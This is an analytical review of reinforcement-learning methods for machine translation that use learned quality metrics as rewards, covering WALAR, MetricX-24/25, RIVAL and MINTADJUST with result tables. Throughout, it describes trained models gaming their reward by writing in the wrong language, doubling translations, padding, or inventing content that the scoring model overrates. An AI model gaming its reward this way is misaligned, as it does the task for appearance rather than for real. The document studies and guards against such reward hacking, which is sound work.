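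### Results for three models

Liu and colleagues trained two more models with the full reward. The table shows averages over the test directions before and after training. The learned metrics used references, and wrong-language output got the lowest possible score.

| Model | spBLEU | xCOMET | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.75 → 14.25 | 54.06 → 57.90 | −11.79 → −10.42 |
| TranslateGemma-4B | 16.01 → 16.97 | 63.16 → 66.14 | −8.32 → −6.75 |
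| LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca | 17.27 → 19.49 | 64.97 → 71.34 | −7.42 → −5.40 |

All three models improved on every metric. LLaMAX gained the most, and its average score from Gemini 3 Flash, a general language model that Liu and colleagues used as a judge, rose from 57.25 to 67.03 out of 100. Human annotators also preferred the trained system in the two translation directions they compared.

The results are less impressive beside NLLB-200-1.3B, the smaller translation model from He and colleagues' experiments. Without WALAR training, it scored 24.32 spBLEU, almost 5 points more than the best WALAR system, and 71.24 on xCOMET, practically the same as that system. The claim that WALAR achieves the best results applies to general language models of similar size.

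One comparison helps separate the effect of the reward from that of reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence from the original LLaMAX model, kept the one with the highest WALAR reward, and trained on these selections in the ordinary way. This single round of selection raised spBLEU to 18.82, achieving 70% of GRPO's gain, but it achieved only 36% of GRPO's gain on xCOMET and MetricX-24. GRPO's additional benefit is therefore concentrated on learned metrics. Some of that benefit may be overoptimisation, because MetricX-24 is part of the reward. The judge's scores would help settle this, but the paper reports them only for the original model and the GRPO version.

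The language check worked best for the languages the system could already write. For translation into Swahili, the share of LLaMAX output in the right language rose from 83% to nearly 100%. For translation out of the seven languages into all the others, it rose only from about 90% to 92.5%. Some of those target languages were not in the training data, because MetricX-24 does not support them or because they are written without spaces between words. These test figures also come from GlotLID, so they would omit any error that it missed during training.

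Liu and colleagues tested translation from English, Arabic and Chinese in 303 directions and found gains for target languages in the training set and for some outside it. But the starting model still limits the results. Qwen3-8B could hardly translate into Swahili before training, with an average spBLEU of 1.29, and WALAR raised this only to 3.35.

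## Teaching the scoring model to recognise bad translations

WALAR's language check and alignment score correct the reward without changing the QE model, so MetricX-24 still gives a good score to a Korean sentence when the user asked for Chinese. The alternative is to train the QE model to give bad translations low scores. Google had already tried this with MetricX-24 by adding artificial bad translations to its training data. A team at the Chinese video site Bilibili instead kept retraining its QE model on the translation system's latest output.

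### Seven kinds of artificial example

WMT's rated translations include few very bad ones, so Juraska and colleagues made their own. For most types of artificial translation, they sampled 500 examples from each of 49 language pairs, altered the translation and assigned an MQM penalty from 0 to 25. They built a test set in the same way from newer data, pairing each artificial translation with a normal one. The model should score the better of the two higher.

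The table shows the accuracy of the main MetricX-24 model when it has no reference. Both versions also trained on ordinary DA and MQM ratings.

| Type | How Google made it | Penalty | Accuracy without artificial examples | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | empty string | 25 | 66.1% | 93.7% |
| Gibberish | random words in the target language | 25 | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Fluent but unrelated | reference for a different source, in the same language | 25 | 95.3% | 99.4% |
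| Undertranslation | one sentence removed, or 20–80% of the words cut from the end | 5–25 | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| Duplication | translation written twice | 25 | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Missing punctuation | reference without its final punctuation mark | 1 | 73.9% | 69.3% |
| Matches the reference | the reference itself | 0 | 62.6% | 64.1% |

The artificial examples helped most with empty output. The training data had one artificial example of each type for every 100 ordinary examples in the first stage and one for every 5,000 in the second. Given the paper's batch size and number of steps, that is about 41,000 examples of each type in the first stage and about 400 in the second.

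Juraska and colleagues left the duplication examples out of training because the model recognised doubled text without them. This ability came mostly from the DA ratings. A version whose second training stage used only MQM ratings scored 63.0% on duplication, and adding DA ratings raised this to 97.9%. Adding the artificial examples instead raised it to 84.4%, although none of them contained doubled text. Artificial examples can therefore help a little with failures they do not contain, though each figure comes from a single training run.

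The training examples included missing punctuation, but the model did not learn to recognise it. Juraska and colleagues suspect that their labels were the cause. They gave every reference missing its final punctuation mark a penalty of 1, as if it had no other faults. If a reference already deserved a penalty of 4, the example trained the model to penalise it too little. The low accuracy on references is simpler to explain, because a model without access to the reference has no basis for scoring a poor reference above a good machine translation.

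### What the examples left out

None of the seven types is a translation into the wrong language or a copy of the source. Even the gibberish consists of words from the target language. So the artificial data didn't teach MetricX-24 to give good text in another language a bad score. This gap helps explain how the system trained on MetricX-24 alone could end up writing in the wrong language 92% of the time.

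Google could easily have added examples of copied source text to MetricX-24's training data. Wrong-language examples would have contradicted the ordinary data, because the model's input does not name the requested language. For example, a good Russian translation would need a penalty of 25 when the user wanted Ukrainian, but the same source and translation in the English–Russian data would have a penalty near 0, so the model would learn a value in between.

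The examples also miss most kinds of added content. Duplication is the only type of example that makes a translation longer, and Google did not train on it, although *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* describes the examples as covering overtranslation. The examples therefore also did not cover the padding that appeared in WALAR after the language check was added.

Doubled translations are harder to classify. MetricX-24 ranked them correctly in 98% of test pairs, yet a small Qwen model trained on its scores learned to write every translation twice. A ranking counts as correct if the doubled text scores lower than the original by any margin. In Liu and colleagues' example, MetricX-24 deducted less than 3 points for a doubled translation, whereas Google had assigned such text a deduction of 25. The Qwen output also had a heading between the two copies, while the test examples had only a space.

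Later tests fit this account. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, damaged the reference instead of the translation and measured how much the score changed. Replacing the reference with a translation into an unrelated language worsened the MetricX-24 score by only 0.78 points on average, while replacing parts of it with source text worsened the score by 9.56. This difference may be why the off-target examples from WALAR include paraphrases of the source but no exact copies. The comparison is indirect, though, and typing errors in the reference worsened the score by 8.10 points, so the large change may be due more to damaged text in general than to copying.

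*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) found that MetricX-24 was the most sensitive to errors overall of the metrics it tested, and attributes this to the artificial examples in its training data. Among the errors MetricX-24 detected poorly was output in modern Chinese instead of English. The pattern was similar with and without a reference translation.

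### Later QE models

MetricX-25, Google's successor from October 2025, removes this obstacle by naming the source and target languages in the input, sometimes with the country, as in "English (United Kingdom)". The developers wanted to prevent the opposite mistake, where the model penalises text that was rightly left untranslated or mistakes a translation between two dialects for a copy.

The model still needs examples in which the text is not in the named language. MetricX-25 reuses artificial examples from 2024, which include no such cases, and WMT's ordinary data probably contain few. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* reports how well the model's scores agree with human ratings, but it reports no test of wrong-language output.

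WMT's 2025 evaluation provides some evidence from real translations. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) tested how well metrics detect catastrophic translations, meaning those a person rated below 10 out of 100. In three language pairs, many of these translations were in the wrong language, dialect or script. For example, some systems wrote standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of catastrophic translations that a metric flagged with the share of flagged translations that were catastrophic.

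| Scorer | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second human annotator | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude 4, prompted as a judge | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 84% | 58% | 55% |
| MetricX-25, without a reference | 77% | 45% | 51% |
| A model that sees only the source | 76% | 18% | 8% |

The Arabic column looks respectable until one reads the last row. A scorer that never sees the translation gets 76%, and so do many others. If 61% of the translations were catastrophic, flagging all of them would produce exactly this score:

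$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.61}{1 + 0.61} \approx 0.76 .$$

MetricX-25 therefore did hardly better than flagging every translation as catastrophic. It also did worse than the older CometKiwi in all three languages, although CometKiwi's input does not name the requested language. The test covers every kind of catastrophic translation, not just wrong-language output. It is also generous to the scorers, because Lavie and colleagues used the human ratings to choose each scorer's cut-off.

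The same WMT round included *CoDrift*, a collection of 3,326 translations that start correctly and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. According to Lavie and colleagues, CometKiwi and MetricX often give such translations high scores. MetricX-24 had become nearly perfect at rejecting wholly unrelated sentences, so a model can learn to reject the kind of failure in its training examples and still miss a closely related one.

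Some newer work still handles language outside the metric. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) multiplies a quality score by the result of language identification. For MetricX, whose best score is 0, it first converts the penalty $m$ to

$$1 - \sqrt{m/25} ,$$

so that 1 is best and 0 is worst. For translation between low-resource languages, the best correlation with human ratings rose from 0.453 to 0.473, using metrics with a reference. Between high-resource languages it fell from 0.588 to 0.569, perhaps because the language detector's own mistakes outweighed the few errors it caught. The paper suggests that future metrics should have language identification built in.

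### A QE model that falls behind

Artificial examples are fixed before training begins, but the translation system keeps changing as it trains. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *RIVAL*, having encountered it at Bilibili while training a system to translate colloquial Chinese video subtitles into English.

They had no human translations of the subtitles. GPT-4o therefore wrote "strong" translations, and Qwen2.5-7B, the model they wanted to improve, wrote "weak" ones. A much larger Qwen model with 72 billion parameters then learned to score the strong translation $y_s$ above the weak one $y_w$. It estimates the probability that the strong one is better as

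$$Q = \frac{e^{r(x,y_s)}}{e^{r(x,y_s)} + e^{r(x,y_w)}} ,$$

and training raises $\log Q$. The resulting model scores a translation from the source alone, so it is a QE model, although it learned from comparisons instead of human ratings.

The QE model picked the strong translation 99.5% of the time, but it was a poor reward. During GRPO training the reward kept rising, while the gap between the system's translations and the strong ones, as scored by GPT-4o, first narrowed and then widened. The system ended up worse than one trained in the ordinary way on GPT-4o's translations. It had started to add content that was not in the source, and the QE model gave some of these additions high scores. Output length looked normal, so a length check would probably have missed the problem.

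Li and colleagues attribute the failure to a shift in the system's output. All the weak translations came from the untrained Qwen model, so the QE model had learned to recognise that model's mistakes. Once Qwen was trained, it soon made different mistakes. The 99.5% accuracy did not measure how well the QE model recognised these, because the test used the same kind of weak translation as before.

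### The RIVAL loop

RIVAL keeps the QE model up to date by repeating these steps:

1. Pair each strong translation with the current system's translation of the same source, and discard pairs that are nearly identical.
2. Train the QE model to score the strong translation higher.
3. Freeze the QE model and train the translation system on its scores with GRPO, using 16 candidates per source.
4. Translate the QE training sources again with the updated system. These translations become the new weak examples, together with some from earlier rounds.

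The loop treats training as a contest between the QE model $r$ and the translation system $\pi$:

$$\min_{r}\,\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,\pi(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_s)\big] .$$

The system is trained to raise its score relative to the strong translations, while the QE model is trained to lower it. The full formula also penalises the system for moving away from its starting point, but the experiments set the weight of that penalty to 0.

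The ranking loss corrects the worst mistakes most strongly. The magnitude of its gradient with respect to the difference between the two scores is $1-Q$. If an invented translation scores 2 points above the strong one, $Q$ is 0.12 and the magnitude is 0.88. If it scores 2 points below, the magnitude is only 0.12. The next round therefore strongly corrects an exploit that the system has found, provided that the exploit appears in the new weak translations.

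The QE model stays frozen within a round, so the exploit can keep spreading. Training includes examples from earlier rounds partly to make the QE model more robust. Without them, it might stop rejecting an old exploit while learning to reject a new one, and the system could return to the old one. Li and colleagues do not report a run without these older examples, so the examples' effect is unknown.

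### Predicting BLEU as a second task

Ranking alone gives the system a lot of freedom, and Li and colleagues found it unstable over several rounds. For their experiments on WMT data, they gave the QE model a second output that predicts a translation's BLEU score. This output adds an error term to the ranking loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{BLEU}} .$$

As printed, the second term is the difference between the BLEU scores of the strong and weak translations. That cannot be right, because it leaves out the prediction. The text and examples suggest that the term measures the difference between predicted and actual BLEU.

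The strong translation serves as the reference for BLEU. Once the QE model has learned to predict the score, the translation system can train on new sources without a reference. Li and colleagues also hope that a learned prediction will be less sensitive than real BLEU to faulty references. Absolute error worked much better than squared error, with an average prediction error of 0.19 instead of 0.93, though 0.19 is still large on a scale from 0 to 1.

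### What retraining achieved

For subtitles, Li and colleagues used only the ranking score. GPT-4o rated the translations from 1 to 4 on accuracy and three other qualities.

| System | Accuracy | Average rating | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.52 | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| Ordinary training on GPT-4o's translations | 2.97 | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| RIVAL, first round | 2.69 | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| RIVAL, second round | 3.28 | 3.68 | 66.27 |
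| RIVAL, third round | 3.06 | 3.53 | 66.49 |

In the first round, the only mistakes in the QE model's training data come from the untrained system. After the QE model was retrained once, the translation system went from performing worse than one with ordinary training to performing better. Some of the gain may come from the extra training in the second round, although the failed first attempt suggests that more training with an outdated QE model would not have helped much.

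In the third round, quality then fell according to GPT-4o while CometKiwi scores rose slightly, so retraining had evidently not made the reward safe to optimise. GPT-4o is not a neutral judge, since it also wrote the translations that the system was learning to match, but that bias should have raised its ratings as training continued. Li and colleagues also report that its ratings were close to those of three human annotators.

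The WMT experiments compare rewards with and without predicted BLEU.

| System | English–Chinese: BLEU | CometKiwi | Chinese–English: BLEU | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.50 | 65.41 | 25.60 | 68.61 |
| Ordinary training | 38.77 | 71.39 | 32.22 | 71.88 |
| Ranking only, first round | 33.34 | 69.64 | 28.32 | 69.91 |
| Ranking only, third round | 30.14 | 71.91 | 26.73 | 73.28 |
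| Ranking and BLEU, first round | 34.76 | 69.12 | 29.52 | 70.16 |
| Ranking and BLEU, third round | 39.39 | 72.60 | 33.42 | 73.61 |

With ranking alone, BLEU fell in each later round while CometKiwi rose. Feng and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained on CometKiwi. With predicted BLEU, both measures rose in every round and finished above ordinary training. Li and colleagues conclude that predicted BLEU makes the process more stable. They did not try it on subtitles, where the third round had gone wrong, so the experiments do not show whether it would have prevented that decline.

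The gains did not extend to English–German, which was not in the training data. After three rounds of training with predicted BLEU, BLEU had dropped from 27.23 to 25.25 and CometKiwi from 71.53 to 68.74. Ordinary training lowered both scores more, to 22.16 BLEU and 67.88 CometKiwi.

### Fixed examples or a moving target

Artificial examples are easy to produce and need no retraining during a run, but someone has to think of each failure in advance. They also work better for gross errors than for subtle ones. *HydraQE* (2026), which presents a speech-translation QE model trained partly on corruptions modelled on MetricX's, notes that changing one or two words can reverse the meaning or hardly affect it, so an automatic procedure cannot easily assign the right score. The training data also includes ordinary machine translations labelled by MetricX-24 and xCOMET. This is convenient, but the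 new model could learn to miss the same errors as the older ones.

RIVAL takes its examples from the translation system's current output, so nobody has to predict the system's mistakes. But it labels the system's latest translation as worse than the strong one, and this label becomes less reliable as the system improves. By the third round on Chinese–English, the system had matched GPT-4o on CometKiwi, with 73.61 against 73.59. If a new translation is better than its strong counterpart, the QE model learns the wrong preference. Retraining also takes a lot of compute when the QE model has ten times as many parameters as the translation system.

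The papers test only parts of this comparison. Juraska and colleagues show that their examples improve the detection of several failures, but their test set contains the same seven types of failure as the examples, and they did not train a translation system on the scores. Li and colleagues did train one, and found both a benefit from retraining and a later decline. They do not report how often the system invented content before or after retraining, or how often it copied the source text or produced the wrong language.

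Retraining could in principle also deal with wrong-language output. In RIVAL's published examples, the source includes an instruction to translate into English or Chinese, so the QE model apparently receives the name of the requested language. If the translation system drifted into another language, its outputs would then become counterexamples for the next round of retraining. With MetricX-24's input format, retraining would run into the Russian–Ukrainian contradiction, however many rounds the trainer ran.

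## How to tell whether the trained model translates better

A higher score on a second learned metric does not prove that training has improved a translation system. In He and colleagues' experiments, low-resource NLLB collapsed with COMET-QE-DA as the reward, yet average COMET rose by 2.4 points while BLEURT fell by 18. COMET's close relation to COMET-QE cannot fully explain this, because COMET also rose by 2.3 points with UniTE as the reward, while BLEURT fell by 20.

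### Why learned metrics share faults

Most open metrics and QE models that agree well with human judgements were trained on WMT's human ratings, as He and colleagues point out. The rated translations probably include little copied or wrong-language text. COMET and UniTE also build on the same pretrained encoder, so if one overrates a text, the other is likely to overrate it too. Neither takes the requested language as an input, so even with a reference, COMET barely penalises Ukrainian output when Russian was requested.

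BLEURT was also trained on WMT ratings, yet its score fell steeply during the collapse. It does not take the source text as input, so an output cannot score higher by resembling the source. Metrics trained on the same ratings are therefore likely, but not certain, to have the same faults.

Developers also use the same yearly WMT test to choose between metrics. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) argues that this test favours metrics that focus on meaning over those that focus on fluency. The largest CometKiwi model ranked above a MetricX model on the usual test, but below it on a rebalanced version. Metrics that rank highly on the usual test may therefore share a bias towards meaning over fluency, even when their training data differ.

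### Metric interference

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term metric interference for the problem that arises when a metric influences a system's output and the same metric, or a related one, then scores that output. They studied metrics used to select training data and metrics used to select the final translation.

For the first case, they trained Gemma-2B, a small general language model, on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. One version used a random sample. The others used the pairs that CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX scored highest without a reference translation. The three metrics' selections were very different. The xCOMET and MetricX selections shared only about 30 pairs, whereas two random samples would share about 640.

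The evidence for interference through filtering is weak. Pombal and colleagues conclude that metrics favour systems trained on data those metrics selected, and report similar conclusions for other languages. On English–Chinese, each of the three QE metrics did give its best score to the system trained on its own selection. But in their results for English–German, German–English and Chinese–English, all three gave their best score to the system trained on CometKiwi's selection. BLEU and chrF did too, so CometKiwi had probably just selected the best data.

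The effect was much stronger in the second case, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. The system samples several translations of a sentence, scores each one with a metric that uses the other samples in place of reference translations, and outputs the one with the highest average score. Pombal and colleagues used 20 samples from Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised in translation, and compared the results with greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. These are the English–Chinese scores.

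| Output chosen by | BLEU | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44.46 | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 |
| COMET | 40.21 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 |

Someone who selected with COMET and evaluated with CometKiwi would have seen an improvement. BLEU fell by more than 4 points, which could reflect freer wording or worse translations.

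### What happened to individual sentences

Pombal and colleagues measured how COMET and chrF changed for each sentence to separate real improvement from interference. As a control, they compared the 7-billion-parameter Tower model with its 70-billion-parameter version, both using greedy decoding. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When the researchers used COMET to select the output, the two metrics moved in the same direction for about 63% of sentences, and COMET rose while chrF fell for about a third.

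COMET rose by almost 2 points on average even where chrF did not change. In an ordinary comparison, a gap of that size would mean people prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time.

Selecting with BLEURT also distorted COMET, though less. The two metrics have a correlation of 0.75 on these texts. Average COMET fell by 0.2 points in this run, which is less than it normally would when chrF drops by more than 4 points.

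Since chrF measures quality poorly, the comparison with human ratings matters more. For English–Chinese at WMT24, Pombal and colleagues found that COMET also exaggerated the advantage of the COMET-selected Tower system relative to human scores. They show this in a scatter plot but don't quantify it. Automatic metrics had ranked that system first in all 11 of its language pairs, but the human ratings did not confirm this.

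Language-model judges had the same problem. When Prometheus 2, an open judge model, selected Chinese–English translations, the average rating it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while their COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

Pombal and colleagues did not test training with a metric as the reward, but they expect interference to be weaker when a metric is used in training than when it is used to choose the output directly. Their filtering results fit this expectation. However, filtering selects data only once, while reward training selects again in every round, so the effect of selection could build up.

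### MINTADJUST

Their proposed correction, MINTADJUST, replaces the suspect metric's score with an estimate based on other metrics. If COMET selected the output, the method works like this:

1. Take translations from a system that did not use COMET, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a regression model to predict each translation's COMET score from its other scores.
3. Score the suspect system's translations with the other metrics, and use the predicted COMET score in place of the real one.

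MINTADJUST replaces a translation's COMET score with the score a regression model predicts from other metrics. If translations with the same scores on those metrics normally get 85 from COMET, MINTADJUST gives 85 even when COMET gives 88. It needs no human ratings. In the main test, the regression model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees, and the other metrics were chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.

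Pombal and colleagues tested it on pairs of WMT24 systems that included the COMET-selected one. They measured agreement with people by soft pairwise accuracy, which for systems $i$ and $j$ is

$$1 - \left| p^{h}_{ij} - p^{m}_{ij} \right| ,$$

averaged over all pairs. Here $p^h_{ij}$ and $p^m_{ij}$ are p-values for the hypothesis that $i$ is better than $j$, the first from human scores and the second from the metric. A metric does well if it ranks the two systems as people do, with similar confidence.

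| Method | All pairs | Pairs of strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MINTADJUST improved on plain COMET by 0.0001 over all pairs and by 0.007 for strong systems. About 60% of the gain for strong systems came from Japanese–Chinese, where accuracy was still only 0.27, and scores for six of the 11 language pairs did not change. COMET, the metric that had interfered, did better than any other single metric in the table, so switching to a different one would have made this evaluation slightly worse.

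The best version used only reference-based metrics as inputs and training translations from all the other systems. Its accuracy over all pairs was 0.8656, which probably overstates how good it is because it was the best of 18 versions tried on the same data. Still, reference-based inputs gave the best result with every choice of training translations. Using only QE metrics as inputs gave 0.8199, below plain COMET.

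MINTADJUST corrects modest inflation among decent translations, but it seems unlikely to expose a collapse like the one in 2024. If all its input metrics overrate wrong-language text, its predicted score will be too high as well.

### Word overlap

BLEU and chrF do not share the learned metrics' training data or encoders, and they usually give wrong-language output low scores because it rarely matches the reference. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) shows both how useful it is to check results with these metrics and where doing so misleads. In the study, Qwen2.5 models of five sizes produced up to 1,024 translations of each sentence, and CometKiwi was used to choose one.

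For English–Icelandic, scores on four learned metrics rose steadily as the number of candidates grew, even though all four used a reference. But BLEU and chrF++ scores fell for every model except the largest, because the chosen outputs increasingly switched into Chinese. In one example, CometKiwi gave 0.30 to a single candidate in broken Icelandic and 0.80 to the one chosen from 1,024, which was almost entirely in Chinese.

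For English–Japanese, word overlap was the misleading measure. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 passages for each setting. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.7 out of 100 with one candidate and 67.4 with 1,024, about the same as the 32-billion-parameter model with one (67.1). Fifty passages is a small sample, but a 23-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Yet across the languages with plentiful data, smaller models never scored above larger ones on BLEU or chrF++, however many candidates the smaller models had.

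A drop to almost no overlap with the reference translations, as in the 2024 collapse, is a clear sign of failure. A loss of a few BLEU points is harder to interpret, so someone has to read the translations.

### Error rates and language penalties

Counting length and language errors takes little compute and needs no reference translations. It also shows which kind of failure occurred, which a quality score cannot do. The counts should be separate for each translation direction, because an average across directions can hide one that has failed completely. Average length is a poor substitute for the rate of length errors, because outputs that are too short and too long can cancel out.

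These counts leave out hallucinations and any errors the detector misses. Using GlotLID in both the reward and the tests, as in *Mending the Holes*, is therefore also a form of metric interference. Running a different detector on the test output would be a simple safeguard.

Liu and colleagues also built the language check into their quality scores. Their xCOMET\* and MetricX\* give any output in the wrong language the lowest possible score, 0 for xCOMET and −25 for MetricX. If a share $w$ of the outputs is in the wrong language and the rest average $\bar q$, the reported score is

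$$\bar q^{*} = (1-w)\,\bar q + w\,q_{\min} .$$

This makes a collapse into the wrong language obvious, but a gain can now come from a lower $w$, a higher $\bar q$ or both. For translation into Swahili, WALAR training raised LLaMAX's xCOMET\* from 53.7 to 62.2, while the share of output in Swahili rose from 83% to nearly 100%. Dividing each score by the matching share gives a $\bar q$ of about 64 before training and 62 after, so the whole gain could have come from writing in Swahili more often.

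That calculation is rough because xCOMET\* covers fewer source languages than the language count does, and the outputs that switched to Swahili may have come from harder sentences. spBLEU rose from 13.2 to 17.2, more than the language change alone would suggest, so the Swahili itself may have improved. Reporting $w$ and $\bar q$ separately would make it much clearer whether it did.

The penalised scores also do not account for padding, which probably contributed to the fall in spBLEU when WALAR's reward had a language check but no word alignment.

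### Asking people

Human evaluation avoids most of these problems, and WMT relies on it for its official results. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking may favour systems that used QE or MBR decoding to choose their output. For the following year, WMT (2026) planned to stop using automatic scores to drop weaker systems and to have people evaluate every system, except possibly obvious outliers.

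In a test by He and colleagues, professional translators compared RAFT+ with its starting model, the LLaMA-2-7B system before reward training, on English–Chinese and Chinese–English. The translators saw the source and both translations, and chose the better one or neither. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test of LLaMAX before and after WALAR training, on Azerbaijani–Portuguese and English–Kannada. Their annotators were native speakers from the university lab, who saw the two translations in random order.

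| Comparison | Trained system better | Tie | Better or tied | Starting system better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT+, English–Chinese | – | – | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| RAFT+, Chinese–English | – | – | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| WALAR, Azerbaijani–Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 76% | 24% |
| WALAR, English–Kannada | 51% | 39% | 90% | 10% |

The headline results for RAFT+ and WALAR can't be compared directly, because only the RAFT+ figures include ties. RAFT+ was "better or equal" in 92.5% and 87.3% of cases, while annotators preferred WALAR in 42% and 51%. If training had changed nothing, every comparison would be a tie and the trained system would be "better or equal" 100% of the time.

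A fairer measure is the share of wins minus the share of losses. For WALAR, this is 18 percentage points on Azerbaijani–Portuguese and 41 on English–Kannada. For RAFT+ on English–Chinese, wins and ties together make up 92.5%, so the difference could be anywhere from −7.5 points, if all of these were ties, to 85, if none were.

Counting ties the same way for both methods would still not show which is better, because the starting systems and languages differ and some annotators call a tie more readily than others.

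Both studies are also narrow. The RAFT+ comparison covers one language pair with plentiful data, and it uses LLaMA, while all the severe collapses happened to NLLB. The WALAR test covers two of 1,414 directions, and Liu and colleagues do not state how many sentences the annotators compared. That number affects how strong the evidence is for Azerbaijani–Portuguese. If the systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 42 wins to 24 losses would occur about 4% of the time with 100 sentences. With 50 sentences, a split at least as uneven as the corresponding 21 to 12 would occur about 16% of the time.
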